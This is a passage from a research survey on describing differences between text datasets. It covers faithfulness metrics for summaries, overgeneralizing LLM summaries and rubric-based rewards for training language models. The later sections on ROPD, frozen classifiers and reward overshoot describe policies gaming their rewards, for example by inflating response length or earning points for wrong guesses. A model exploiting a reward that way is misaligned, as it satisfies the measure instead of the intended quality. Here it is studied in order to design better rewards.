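A longer list usually covers more, but each addition tends to help less. Bravansky and colleagues used their predicates to predict human preferences in two datasets and compared them with 14 expert-written features.

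| Features | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| Top 14 | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Top 50 | 68.1% | 67.9% |
| 14 written by experts | 68.9% | 65.9% |

Using all 50 features improves on guessing, and the first five alone provide two thirds to three quarters of that improvement. On HH-RLHF, the experts' 14 features did slightly better than the 50 automatic ones, so coverage depends on which features are chosen as well as how many.

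The best length depends on what the list is for. When Movva and colleagues increased the number of features from 32 to 128, the number of distinct features in the Community Alignment data rose from 24 to 72. But across all their datasets, the larger number didn't improve predictions of people's choices. Someone exploring the data might still want all 72, while someone writing a rubric would want fewer, because a judge has to apply every criterion to every rollout. But if the rubric writer shortened the list by predictive value alone, a criterion about asking whether the patient is pregnant would be one of the first they removed.

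## Do the faithfulness metrics made for document summaries work for datasets?

Automatic checks for single-document summaries measure *faithfulness*, or how well the source supports a summary's claims. They work reasonably well for claims about one text but fail for most claims about a corpus, because they only test whether some passage supports a claim, and a claim about a corpus depends on how many texts support it.

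*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether a statement agrees with a given source, from factuality, which is whether it agrees with the world. For example, an accurate summary of a mistaken medical answer is faithful but not factual.

### How the metrics compute a score

Suppose an expert answer reads "This rash usually clears up within a week. Antibiotics won't help, because a virus causes it." A model summarises it as "The rash always clears up within a week, and antibiotics won't help." The summary wrongly changes "usually" to "always", and the main families of metrics handle this error differently.

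*Entailment* metrics use a model that estimates the probability that one text implies another. Researchers first applied such models to summaries in 2019, but those trained on standard entailment data did poorly. FactCC (2020) was trained on deliberately altered sentences, for instance ones with swapped names or numbers. SummaC (2022) compares every summary sentence with every source sentence, keeps the highest probability for each summary sentence, and averages the results. AlignScore (2023) compares summary sentences with longer chunks of the source and was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks. *Faithful by Design* (2026) still uses the basic calculation, scoring summaries of clinical trials by the share of sentences for which the model estimates a probability above 0.5 that the trial record implies them. In the rash example, a good entailment model would reject the whole sentence,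 because "usually" doesn't imply "always".

*Question-answering* metrics, such as QAGS (2020) and QAFactEval (2022), generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source, and compare the answers. The question "How long does the rash take to clear up?" gets the answer "within a week" from both texts, so the metric misses the error unless another question targets "always".

FActScore (2023) splits a text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each make one claim, and reports the share that the evidence supports. The summary of the rash answer contains two such facts and would score 50%.

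Newer checkers are language models that judge whether a source supports a claim. Some are large general models prompted for the task, while others are small models trained for it. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to write realistic factual errors as training data for a small model, which matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a checker that also explains its verdicts. Training rewarded the checker for a correct verdict, and rewarded it more if its explanation also led a weaker model to the correct verdict.

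### How well checkers agree with people

Results depend heavily on which summaries the checkers receive. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers on four datasets. It used *balanced accuracy*, the average of a checker's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) labelled 2,044 sentences, many from newer models such as GPT-5. Si and colleagues used twelve datasets and *macro-F1*, which combines precision and recall for each of the two labels, then averages the two scores.

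| Checker | Tamber and colleagues, balanced accuracy | Ding and colleagues, balanced accuracy | Si and colleagues, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 58.3% | – | 75.6% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.5% | 60.8% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | – | 76.1% |
| GPT-5 | – | 82.5% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 86.1% |
| FaithLens (8 billion parameters) | – | – | 86.4% |

The columns aren't directly comparable. Si and colleagues used the cleaned versions of the datasets from *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), which found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. It removed the ambiguous ones, which probably made the test easier. One of Tamber and colleagues' four datasets, *FaithBench* (2024), is deliberately hard. It uses articles whose summaries had divided existing checkers, and the best checker in Tamber and colleagues' main comparison reached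 only 68.8% on it. Accuracy rose to 84.0% when the checker also received nine other summaries of the same article, labelled by people, but a new dataset has no such labels.

Checkers are also better at recognising supported claims than unsupported ones, as *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) found in earlier studies. On Ding and colleagues' sentences, GPT-5 caught 71% of the unfaithful ones and MiniCheck 26%, although both correctly judged about 95% of the faithful ones. More complicated material is even harder to check. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports about 72% accuracy for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on English cases involving AI agents.

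The human labels are also flawed. A summary should count as faithful only if every sentence is, but most datasets have one label for the whole summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators had followed this rule. They had five language models score each sentence, then compared people's labels with the lowest sentence score, which represents the strict rule, and with the average score. On two of four benchmarks, people's labels correlated better with the average for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

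The models could have been too strict, so an annotator reviewed summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. Of 78 flagged sentences, 61 contained an error. A lenient checker can therefore agree with people more often than a strict one that catches real errors. The same could happen if someone gives a single label to a list of ten claims about a dataset, so it is safer to label each claim separately.

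### When one supporting text is enough

Suppose 3 of 1,000 reviews of a phone complain about its battery, and a summary says "Reviewers complain about the battery." A checker that requires only one supporting passage will accept the statement, although most readers would take it to mean that the complaint is common. *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (Malon, 2023) cites several studies that use this standard, counting a statement as faithful if even one review supports it.

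Such a checker also becomes less reliable as the source grows. Suppose it wrongly finds support in 0.5% of passages, and its errors are independent. For a claim with no support at all, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

for n passages. This is about 10% for a document of 20 sentences but 99% for 1,000 reviews. A metric that keeps the highest score, as SummaC does, would therefore accept almost anything about a large corpus.

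A quantifier causes the opposite error. If 900 reviews complained about the battery, "Most reviewers complain about the battery" would be true, but a strict checker that reads one review at a time would reject it because no single review implies it.

These metrics can reject a true comparison or accept a false one. No single answer implies that experts state their certainty more often than the model does, so a metric can reject that claim even though it is true. Splitting it into "experts state their certainty" and "the model states its certainty" gives two checkable parts, and both have support. However, the false claim that the model states its certainty more often splits into the same two parts, so it passes too. Splitting seldom helps much even with ordinary documents. In Si and colleagues' tests, it changed the checkers' average scores by at most half a point.

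These metrics can't detect omissions because they check only the statements in the summary. If 400 reviews complain about the screen and three about the battery, a summary that mentions only the battery complaints still gets a perfect score.

Giving the checker all 1,000 reviews in one prompt would let it assess how common a complaint is, though perhaps not accurately. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, 2023) tested summarization models, including GPT-4, and found that their summaries changed too little when the ratio of positive to negative reviews changed, and too much when only the order of the reviews changed. A model that checks summaries could have the same weakness.

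### Counting the texts that support a statement

Malon proposed a metric that rewards statements with many supporting reviews. For a summary S of n sentences and a set R of m reviews, *opinion prevalence* is

Prev(R, S) = (1/mn) · Σₖ τₖ ρₖ Σᵢ C(xᵢ, yₖ)

where C(xᵢ, yₖ) is 1 if review xᵢ implies summary sentence yₖ and 0 otherwise. The other two factors prevent easy ways of raising the score. τₖ is 0 if the sentence follows from merely having bought the product, as "It is a phone" does. ρₖ is 0 if an earlier sentence in the summary already implies it.

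If 3 of 1,000 reviews imply "The battery is poor" and 600 imply "The screen is bright", a summary with these two sentences scores (0.003 + 0.6)/2 ≈ 0.30. A metric that requires only one supporting review per sentence would give it 100%.

To choose a model for C, Malon asked crowdworkers whether the review and the summary sentence matched in each of 1,920 pairs. SummaC did best, with a balanced accuracy of 80% when it compared the summary sentence with the whole review and 73% when it compared the two one review sentence at a time. QAFactEval reached only 60%. One of its questions was "What type of shoes run a bit narrow?" The answer is the type of shoe, which is the same in every review of that product, so the question doesn't test whether the reviewer found the shoes narrow.

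Malon then scored summaries that each covered eight reviews. Human-written summaries scored 0.22 to 0.24, so a typical sentence had support from about two of the eight reviews. Sentences picked at random from the reviews got 0.18 to 0.19. A simple program that picked the sentences with the most support scored 0.47. Part of its lead is probably artificial, because it chose sentences with the same model that scored them. Even so, the results suggest people are poor at estimating how common an opinion is, which makes human summaries a doubtful standard for this purpose.

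High prevalence isn't the same as faithfulness, though. "A few reviewers report that the battery caught fire" may be accurate and more important than anything else in the summary, but it would lower the score. Malon warns that the metric can overlook rare dangers like this. The metric also doesn't check whether "a few" or "most" matches the actual number of reviewers. The scoring instructions in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) come closer to measuring faithfulness. They tell a language model to consider the prevalence that a summary implies, list missing and unsupported opinions, and rate whether the summary preserves disagreements between reviewers. But the ratings are still the model's overall judgments on a scale from zero to ten.

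For most claims about a dataset, it is simpler to rewrite the claim as a predicate and report how often it holds:

| Original claim | Predicate for one text | Claim with its count |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers complain about the battery | "complains about the battery" | 3 of 1,000 reviews (0.3%) do |
| Most reviewers like the screen | "praises the screen" | 600 of 1,000 (60%) do |
| Experts state their certainty more often than the model | "states how certain the advice is" | 62% of expert answers and 41% of model answers do |
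| Nobody mentions the charger | "mentions the charger" | None of 1,000 does, so the rate among similar reviews is probably below 0.3% |

The checker then has to decide only whether one text satisfies one predicate, which is close to its original task. Its mistakes still matter, especially for rare predicates. If a checker were right about 80% of the reviews that complain about the battery and 80% of those that don't, it would count about 202 complaints instead of 3. Omissions need a different approach because there is no claim to rewrite. Someone has to suggest the predicate "complains about the screen" before anyone can count the reviews that satisfy it.

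### Summaries that broaden their sources

Machine summaries often drop the limits that a count would make explicit. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the research abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

- replacing a claim about specific or counted people with a *generic*, an unquantified claim about a whole category, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events"
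- changing the past tense, which describes the people studied, to the present
- turning a finding into a recommendation.

For example, one trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain other treatments or none. Llama 3.3 70B's summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

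The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained at least one broad conclusion. One prompt was only a request for a summary, and another added an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
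| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Across all the abstracts, it roughly doubled the odds that a summary would draw a broad conclusion. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut those odds by 76%. For 100 full articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries that experts had written for a medical newsletter.

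Odds ratios can make these effects sound larger than they are. The paper describes Llama 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, but that figure compares odds. The share of texts with such a conclusion rose from 20% to 89%, or about four and a half times. The study shows only that the summaries went beyond their sources, and other evidence may justify their broader conclusions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

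Whether a generic claim overstates a finding also depends on who reads it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed research conclusions to 432 people and collected 100 sets of ratings from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely the conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. Biomedical researchers rated generics about half a point lower than laypeople did, while DeepSeek rated them half a point higher and ChatGPT-5 a quarter of a point higher.

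In a separate question about how best to report a finding, 6% of the people chose a bare generic, but ChatGPT-5 did so in 52% of its responses. A checker built on such a model might not flag a summary that turns "62% of expert answers state their certainty" into "Experts state their certainty". If the summary reports the count instead, its meaning doesn't depend on how broadly each reader interprets a generic.

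Working from condensed material may add to the problem. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in the fields where the ratings differed, a language model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion. The study covered one model and a few journals. Systems that describe datasets often write from condensed material too, such as notes or feature labels, which may also have lost the original qualifications.

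### Premises that nobody stated

Sometimes the source supports a claim only with the help of something that it doesn't contain. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, which reported that he had won his sixth green jacket. A summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. This is correct, but only a reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket can tell. Ding and colleagues call such a sentence *out-dependent*. If D is the document, E is outside knowledge and s is the sentence, then

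D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s

which means that the document alone doesn't imply the sentence, but the document and outside knowledge together do. About 9% of the sentences they labelled were of this kind. Language models mostly classified them as faithful, without indicating that they relied on outside knowledge.

Descriptions of datasets often depend on such premises. "Experts recommend blood thinners more often" may be based on answers that mention only warfarin, and it holds if warfarin counts as a blood thinner. "Experts are more cautious" depends on a more doubtful premise, that stating how certain the advice is amounts to caution. An answer that includes "I am completely certain" meets that description, but few readers would call it cautious. A count can therefore confirm that experts state their certainty more often without supporting the claim that they are more cautious.

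*Thesis Proposal* (Onderková, 2026) studies this problem in statements about tables. Two annotators can both read a table correctly and still disagree about whether a statement is faithful because they assumed different things. For example, a weather report may use "fresh breeze" for a specific range of wind speeds, which a meteorologist knows and most readers don't. Similarly, a low rating may mean good performance in one country and bad performance in another.

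Onderková also discusses true statements that mislead by suggesting that something is unique. "Alice has two cookies" suggests a contrast with Bob, but Bob may have two as well. The proposal combines both problems in a score for how well a statement is grounded:

LG = e^(−f(A, M))

A grows with the number of missing assumptions and the number of ways to interpret each one, and M counts misleading claims. The score is 1 for a statement with neither problem and falls towards 0 as problems accumulate. Onderková hasn't determined the function f, so the formula can't be used to score anything yet.

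Finding the missing assumptions automatically is also difficult. One approach translates a statement into a formal query, so "Australia and England have the same number of wins" becomes an instruction to find both countries' rows and compare their "wins" values. Onderková examined 20 statements that this method flagged and found missing assumptions in two and misleading claims in another two. A language model that looked for missing assumptions directly flagged 29% of statements, which Onderková considers far too many.

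Exact calculation doesn't solve the problem either. Onderková built a system that writes database queries, runs them, and describes the results. It made fewer incorrect statements than a model that wrote directly from the table, but a greater number of misleading ones, so overall quality was about the same.

Existing entailment metrics are a poor substitute for these checks. On statements about tables, two of them correlated only weakly with people's judgments (0.12 and 0.11), compared with 0.53 for a language model acting as judge. Automatic metrics were also much less reliable for comparisons and rankings than for simple facts, and descriptions of differences are mostly comparisons.

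### What the metrics can still check

Document checkers are still useful for the parts of a description that concern individual texts. Suppose the medical group's description gives both prevalences and adds that "one expert warned that the rash might return, and another cited a trial from 2019." The group can look up the two answers and confirm from its records that experts wrote them. A checker can then compare each paraphrase with its answer. For exact quotations, a text search takes less compute and is more reliable than any model.

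The checker's verdicts can also help people decide which sentences to check themselves. Ding and colleagues separate sentences that restate something explicit in the document from those that need some inference. When GPT-5 had access to relevant web pages, it labelled more than 60% of sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. A group could accept the sentences labelled explicitly supported and have people check the rest.

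Small checkers are also cheap enough to apply many predicates to every text. Si and colleagues report that 1,200 judgments cost about $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and $0.10 with FaithLens. At those rates, testing 20 predicates on all 2,000 medical answers would cost about $510 with GPT-5.2 and about $3 with FaithLens. The group would still need people to label some answers from both corpora, because a checker that does well on news summaries may do badly on medical advice.

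## How does a description of a difference become a reward?

A judge that can tell whether a predicate holds for one text can also score the responses of a model in training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) sorts methods that do this by how their criteria arise. Some apply the same principles to every prompt, some write criteria for each prompt, and some revise their criteria as the policy changes. Hong and colleagues' method, Rubric-based On-Policy Distillation (ROPD), compares a teacher's responses with the policy's latest ones and writes a new rubric for every prompt, so each rubric is a small description of how the two differ.

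### From twelve responses to one update

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". Many methods use the probability that the teacher would have given to each token the student wrote, but companies often sell access to a model's text without these probabilities. ROPD needs only the text. For every prompt, it goes through five steps:

1. The teacher writes four responses, and the student, which is the policy, writes eight rollouts.
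2. A language model, the Rubricator, receives all twelve and writes one rubric of 4 to 12 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5.
3. The same model, now acting as the Verifier, receives one rollout at a time and answers yes or no for each criterion. In this role, it has no access to the teacher's responses and isn't told who wrote the rollout.
4. The rollout's reward is its weighted pass rate, the weights of the criteria it meets divided by the sum of all the weights.
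5. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the eight rollouts from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. It then makes rollouts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

The Rubricator is instructed to write criteria that most teacher responses probably meet and most student rollouts don't. Each criterion must apply to a single response, and none may require a particular teacher's method or final answer. A criterion that all eight rollouts meet, or that none meets, doesn't affect training because it adds the same amount to every reward.

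No step tests the criteria on held-out responses, and chance differences are common with so few texts. Suppose the teacher and the student each check the result in half of their responses. For about 11% of prompts, at least three of the four teacher responses will include a check and at most three of the eight student rollouts will. The Rubricator could easily report this as a difference. Such mistakes cancel out over many prompts only if the Rubricator rewards the absence of a habit as readily as its presence, but its instructions ask it to look for merits.

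### A scored example

One of the problems concerns whole numbers n for which n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. There are none, because the first three terms equal n(n + 1)(n + 2), which is always even. Adding 1 makes the total odd, and an odd number can't be divisible by 2024. Rollout A factorised the expression correctly but never made the general argument about odd and even numbers. Rollout C made up a derivation and guessed 337.

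| Criterion | Weight | Rollout A | Rollout C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an explicit final answer | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Identifies the conflict between odd and even | 5 | No | No |
| Factorises the expression correctly | 4 | Yes | No |
| Argues coherently from step to step | 5 | Yes | No |
| Makes no invented numerical claims or guesses | 3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 17/22 ≈ 0.77 | 5/22 ≈ 0.23 |

A judge that gave each rollout a single overall score rated them 0.70 and 0.55. The rubric's margin is 3.6 times as wide. Hong and colleagues emphasise this, but the width matters less than it seems to because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If these were the only two rollouts, both scoring methods would lead to the same update. In a group of eight, the order and relative spacing of the rewards matter.

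Rollout C got five points on the first criterion for giving an explicit answer, even though it was a wrong guess. The ban on requiring the teacher's answer protects the student from the teacher's mistakes, but a wrong guess can then earn nearly a quarter of the reward.

### How well the rewards worked

Hong and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3 4B with Qwen3 30B as the teacher and tested it on problems from four mathematics competitions. It solved 15.63% on average before training and 45.87% after ROPD. A standard method that uses the teacher's token probabilities reached 32.82%, and the teacher scored 56.46%. On one competition, ROPD matched that method's best result after about 1,600 training samples instead of 15,400. But the gains depend on the student. Gemma 3 4B, with GPT-5.2 as its teacher, improved only from 6.88% to 8.38%.

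To explain ROPD's advantage, they measured how often each reward ranks a correct response above an incorrect one. They report an AUC of 0.90 for the rubric and 0.35 for the teacher's likelihood, which is the average log-probability the teacher gives to the response's tokens. An AUC of 0.35 means the likelihood tended to rank incorrect responses above correct ones. Both figures come from students that ROPD had already trained, and the contrast is smaller for the untrained student. The table also gives the share of responses that each reward would push in the wrong direction, relative to the other rollouts for the same problem.

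| Source of the responses | Rubric: AUC | Rubric: wrong direction | Likelihood: AUC | Likelihood: wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 0.86 | 25% | 0.66 | 47% |
| Students trained on token probabilities | 0.88 | 20% | 0.52 | 50% |
| Students trained with ROPD | 0.90 | 15% | 0.35 | 60% |

The rubric was the better guide in every row, but it would still have pushed a quarter of the untrained student's responses the wrong way.

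Researchers can calculate these figures because each competition problem has a known answer. They could also use the answer key to reward correct answers directly, but the main results don't include that comparison. The key is even more important because the teacher also served as Rubricator and Verifier, so a mistake it makes consistently can enter the example responses, the criteria and the verdicts. An answer key would expose such mistakes in mathematics, but most questions in the medical group don't have one.

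ROPD also achieved less outside mathematics. With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, it closed 72% of the gap between student and teacher in the math competitions but only 17% on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. It closed 2% on science questions with known answers, so HealthBench's lack of an answer key can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps training with rubrics helps a student use knowledge it already has more than it adds new knowledge.

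### How much the contrast contributes

Hong and colleagues also varied what the Rubricator received. The figures show accuracy on the 30 problems of one competition, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained student, no reward | 24.2% |
| Rubric from the question alone | 60.8% |
| Rubric from the question and teacher responses | 61.4% |
| Rubric from the question and student rollouts | 62.3% |
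| Rubric from both, with four teacher responses | 65.0% |
| Rubric from both, with one teacher response | 47.1% |
| One overall score from the teacher, no rubric | 62.5% |

The researchers conclude that the contrast between teacher and student is central to rubric quality. But a rubric based on the question alone produced 90% of the full method's improvement, and the remaining 4.2 points amount to little more than one problem out of 30. The full method also updated its rubrics as the student changed, whereas the Rubricator wrote the question-only and teacher-only rubrics once, before training. Some of the 4.2 points may therefore come from updating the criteria rather than from the contrast.

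The number of teacher responses had by far the largest effect. With only one, the contrast did much worse than using no teacher responses, probably because the Rubricator turned that solution's particular approach into a requirement and penalised other valid approaches. A difference between one expert's answer and a group of rollouts may describe what is particular to that expert more than what experts have in common.

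### Frozen rubrics and rubrics that learn

In *IterSynth*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote their rubric once and did not revise it. They trained a model to answer difficult questions by searching the web, alternating between a planner, which chooses the next search, and a synthesizer, which updates a summary of the findings. They collected 20 pairs of attempts, each with one success and one failure on the same question. Claude 4.6 Sonnet listed the differences between the attempts in each pair, then condensed the 20 lists into a rubric of at most five items each for the planner and the synthesizer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite applied the rubric to every step of the search.

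Comparing successes with failures comes closer to supporting a recommendation than comparing experts with a model, because the labels measure quality, but it still doesn't establish a cause. For example, a search may end early because the model has found the answer, and rewarding early endings could teach the model to give up. Wu and colleagues limited this risk by giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and adding half the rubric score. If rubric scores run from 0 to 1, no step in a failed search can earn more than a step in a successful one.

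With the reward for correctness alone, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 48.9%. The rubric raised it to 50.7% when the researchers compared planner steps only with other planner steps and synthesizer steps only with synthesizer steps. When they pooled the two roles, the same rubric lowered the average to 47.2%.

A frozen rubric gradually stops being useful as more responses meet its criteria, since GRPO learns nothing from a criterion that every rollout meets. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, therefore train a rubric generator alongside the policy and update both at every step. The generator writes rubrics from the question alone, without reading the policy's answers. Its own reward has four equal parts, which favour rubrics that:

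- give the policy's answers widely different scores
- contain criteria that differ from one another
- resemble a reference rubric written in advance
- help the policy revise its answers so that they score better on the reference rubric.

After training on medical questions, Qwen3 4B scored 36.6% of the available points on difficult HealthBench cases, compared with 27.8% when trained on the fixed reference rubrics and 22.5% for the original model. The same judge model scored the answers in training and in the test, so part of the gain may be specific to that judge.

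The reference rubrics also kept the generator's rubrics tied to answer quality. Without them, the policy still reached 34.0% on HealthBench, but on a second medical benchmark it fell to 41.7%, below the original model's 56.0%. With them, it reached 60.5% on the second benchmark. Rewarding a rubric for separating answers doesn't ensure that it separates good answers from bad ones. For example, if half of the answers began with a vowel, the rubric "Begins with a vowel" would separate them perfectly, regardless of their quality.

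### Why a true description can be a bad target

Most of ROPD's criteria for mathematics, such as coherence, are safe to maximise in one respect, because a good solution should nearly always meet them. But the medical experts state the certainty of their advice in 62% of answers, and they may have good reasons for omitting it from the other 38%.

Suppose each answer that states its certainty earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. If the policy does so at a rate of p, its expected reward is

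1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

which is highest at p = 1. The experts' rate is the reason the criterion exists, but it doesn't appear in the formula. Training would push just as hard if the experts' rate were 45% or 95%.

The policy starts out stating its certainty in 41% of rollouts, 21 percentage points below the experts' 62%. Training raises the rate to the experts' level and then past it. At 83% the policy is as far from the experts as it was at the start, and at 100% it is 38 points away. Nothing pushes the rate back down, although training slows near the top because more groups of eight rollouts are unanimous, and unanimous groups have no effect. At a rate of 90%, all eight rollouts state their certainty in 43% of groups.

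A model trained to predict the experts' text has a different objective, since it predicts best when it reproduces the experts' rates. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) illustrates the contrast using models trained on texts in which a rule occasionally changes.

 

After a single failure of one such rule, a model in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* switched to the alternative with 22% probability, close to the 21% that ideal Bayesian reasoning gives. After reward training, the probability fell to 10%, because switching so soon didn't increase its reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise notes that maximising expected reward can concentrate most of a policy's probability on single outputs.

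Imitation also has limits. When Hong and colleagues trained their student directly on the teacher's text, the student's average in the competitions rose only from 15.63% to 17.29%.

### Matching a rate

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of requirement. A *pointwise* constraint applies to every text, such as "speaks about sports". A *distributional* constraint applies to the whole set, such as "half of the texts mention a woman". A reward for individual texts suits pointwise constraints but can't express distributional ones, because whether another text should mention a woman depends on how many of the others do. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) also defines its constraints as yes-or-no features with desired percentages, which correspond to predicates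 with a target prevalence in the terms used for descriptions.

Khalifa and colleagues look for the distribution that has the desired rate and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For a single predicate, the solution is

p(x) ∝ a(x) · e^(λφ(x))

where a(x) is the original model's probability of text x, and φ(x) is 1 if the predicate holds and 0 otherwise. The formula multiplies the odds of the predicate by e^λ. In the medical example, the odds must rise from 0.41/0.59 ≈ 0.69 to 0.62/0.38 ≈ 1.63, so λ is about 0.85.

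Ordinary reward training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, equal to β times the KL divergence. If each answer that meets the criterion earns a reward of 1, the best policy has the same form, with λ = 1/β. With a β of about 1.17, 62% of its answers would meet the criterion, and with a β of 0.1, more than 99.9% would. The penalty therefore prevents overshoot only if someone chooses β based on the experts' rate.

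Finding the right distribution is easier than training a model to produce it. Khalifa and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, 7.4% of them about women. They aimed for 50%, but the trained model reached about 36%.

The medical group could instead adjust the criterion's weight during training. To reduce the squared distance (0.62 − p)², it should make the weight proportional to 0.62 − p, which is the description's validity measured against the current policy. The weight starts at 0.21, reaches zero when the rates match and becomes negative if the policy overshoots. However, if the rubric has only one criterion, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the weight and leaves only its sign.

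### Criteria with conditions

A model can match the experts' overall rate exactly and still behave wrongly. Suppose the evidence is weak for 600 of the 1,000 medical questions and strong for the other 400. The experts state their certainty mostly when the evidence is weak, while the model does so at nearly the same rate in both cases. The last column shows the distance from the experts, averaged over all the questions.

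| | Weak evidence | Strong evidence | All questions | Average distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 20% | 62% | – |
| Model before training | 45% | 35% | 41% | 33 points |
| Reward every statement of certainty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 38 points |
| Match the overall rate | 66% | 56% | 62% | 29 points |
| Reward it if evidence is weak, penalise it if strong | 100% | 0% | 60% | 14 points |

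The fourth row uses the formula of Khalifa and colleagues, which multiplies the odds by the same factor for both kinds of question. This makes the overall rate exactly right, but the model then states its certainty in 56% of answers where the evidence is strong. That rate is further from the experts' 20% than it was before training.

The conditional criterion does best even though it maximises instead of matching a rate. Maximising does little harm when the experts' rate within each condition is close to 0% or 100%, so a good condition explains most of the variation in what the experts do. The condition also requires the judge to decide whether the evidence is weak, and mistakes about that would reward the wrong answers.

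Rubrics for individual prompts can capture such a condition without stating it. If the group had four expert answers to each question, at least three would state their certainty on about 95% of the questions with weak evidence, but on only 3% of those with strong evidence. A Rubricator that looked for agreement among the experts would therefore include the criterion mostly for questions with weak evidence. This fails if the experts' habit doesn't depend on the question. If each expert stated their certainty 62% of the time on every question, at least three of the four would do so on about half of the questions. The criterion would then appear in about half of the rubrics, and because the others wouldn't penalise the habit, the policy's rate would still drift towards 100%.

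### When the policy has moved

A description compares two corpora, and training changes one of them. "Experts more often state how certain the advice is" is true when the policy's rate is 41%, but false once it reaches the experts' rate of 62%. Beyond that, the policy does it more often than the experts, yet a frozen reward still rewards it for doing so.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) fitted a simple classifier to distinguish "expert" responses, written by GPT-5.1, from those of a policy, Qwen2.5 3B, that had been trained on the expert responses. The classifier used eight named features, including length, helpfulness and topic. The reward for a response was the classifier's confidence that it came from an expert.

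With the classifier frozen, the policy's average response grew from 574 tokens early in training to 1,480, while expert responses averaged 532. The classifier had learned to associate length with experts, and it kept rewarding longer responses long after the policy's exceeded the experts' in length. Its AUC for recognising experts fell to 0.076, meaning it nearly always rated the policy's responses as more expert-like than the experts'.

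Wiliński and colleagues then refitted the classifier on recent responses throughout training. The average response length stayed near 648 tokens and the AUC near 0.54, so the classifier could barely tell the two sources apart. A judge model preferred the resulting policy's responses to those of the original model in 85.8% of comparisons without a tie, compared with 58.1% for the policy trained with the frozen classifier. When the researchers removed length from the features, refitting made almost no difference (84.6% against 83.7%). In this experiment, refitting helped mainly by correcting for length, which the policy could easily overdo.

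Rewriting a rubric from recent rollouts can work in the same way. Once the policy states its certainty as often as the experts do, the Rubricator should drop that criterion. If the policy overshoots and states its certainty more often than the experts, ROPD's Rubricator would have to word a criterion as an absence, such as "doesn't state certainty when the evidence is clear", because ROPD's weights are always positive. The rubrics of Ding and colleagues can use negative weights instead. Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the policy together can create a feedback loop in which the criteria drift. A fixed set of expert answers guards against this.

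The medical group could pause training at intervals and apply the predicate to 1,000 new rollouts. That would let it estimate the remaining gap to within about 4 percentage points without recounting the expert answers. It should also have people label some of these rollouts, because the judge's error rates on the original model's answers may not hold once the model has been trained to score well with the judge. It should run the proposer again as well, because recounting the old predicate can't reveal a new difference, such as answers that have become three times as long.

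## Where have fluent rubrics misstated what they were meant to capture?

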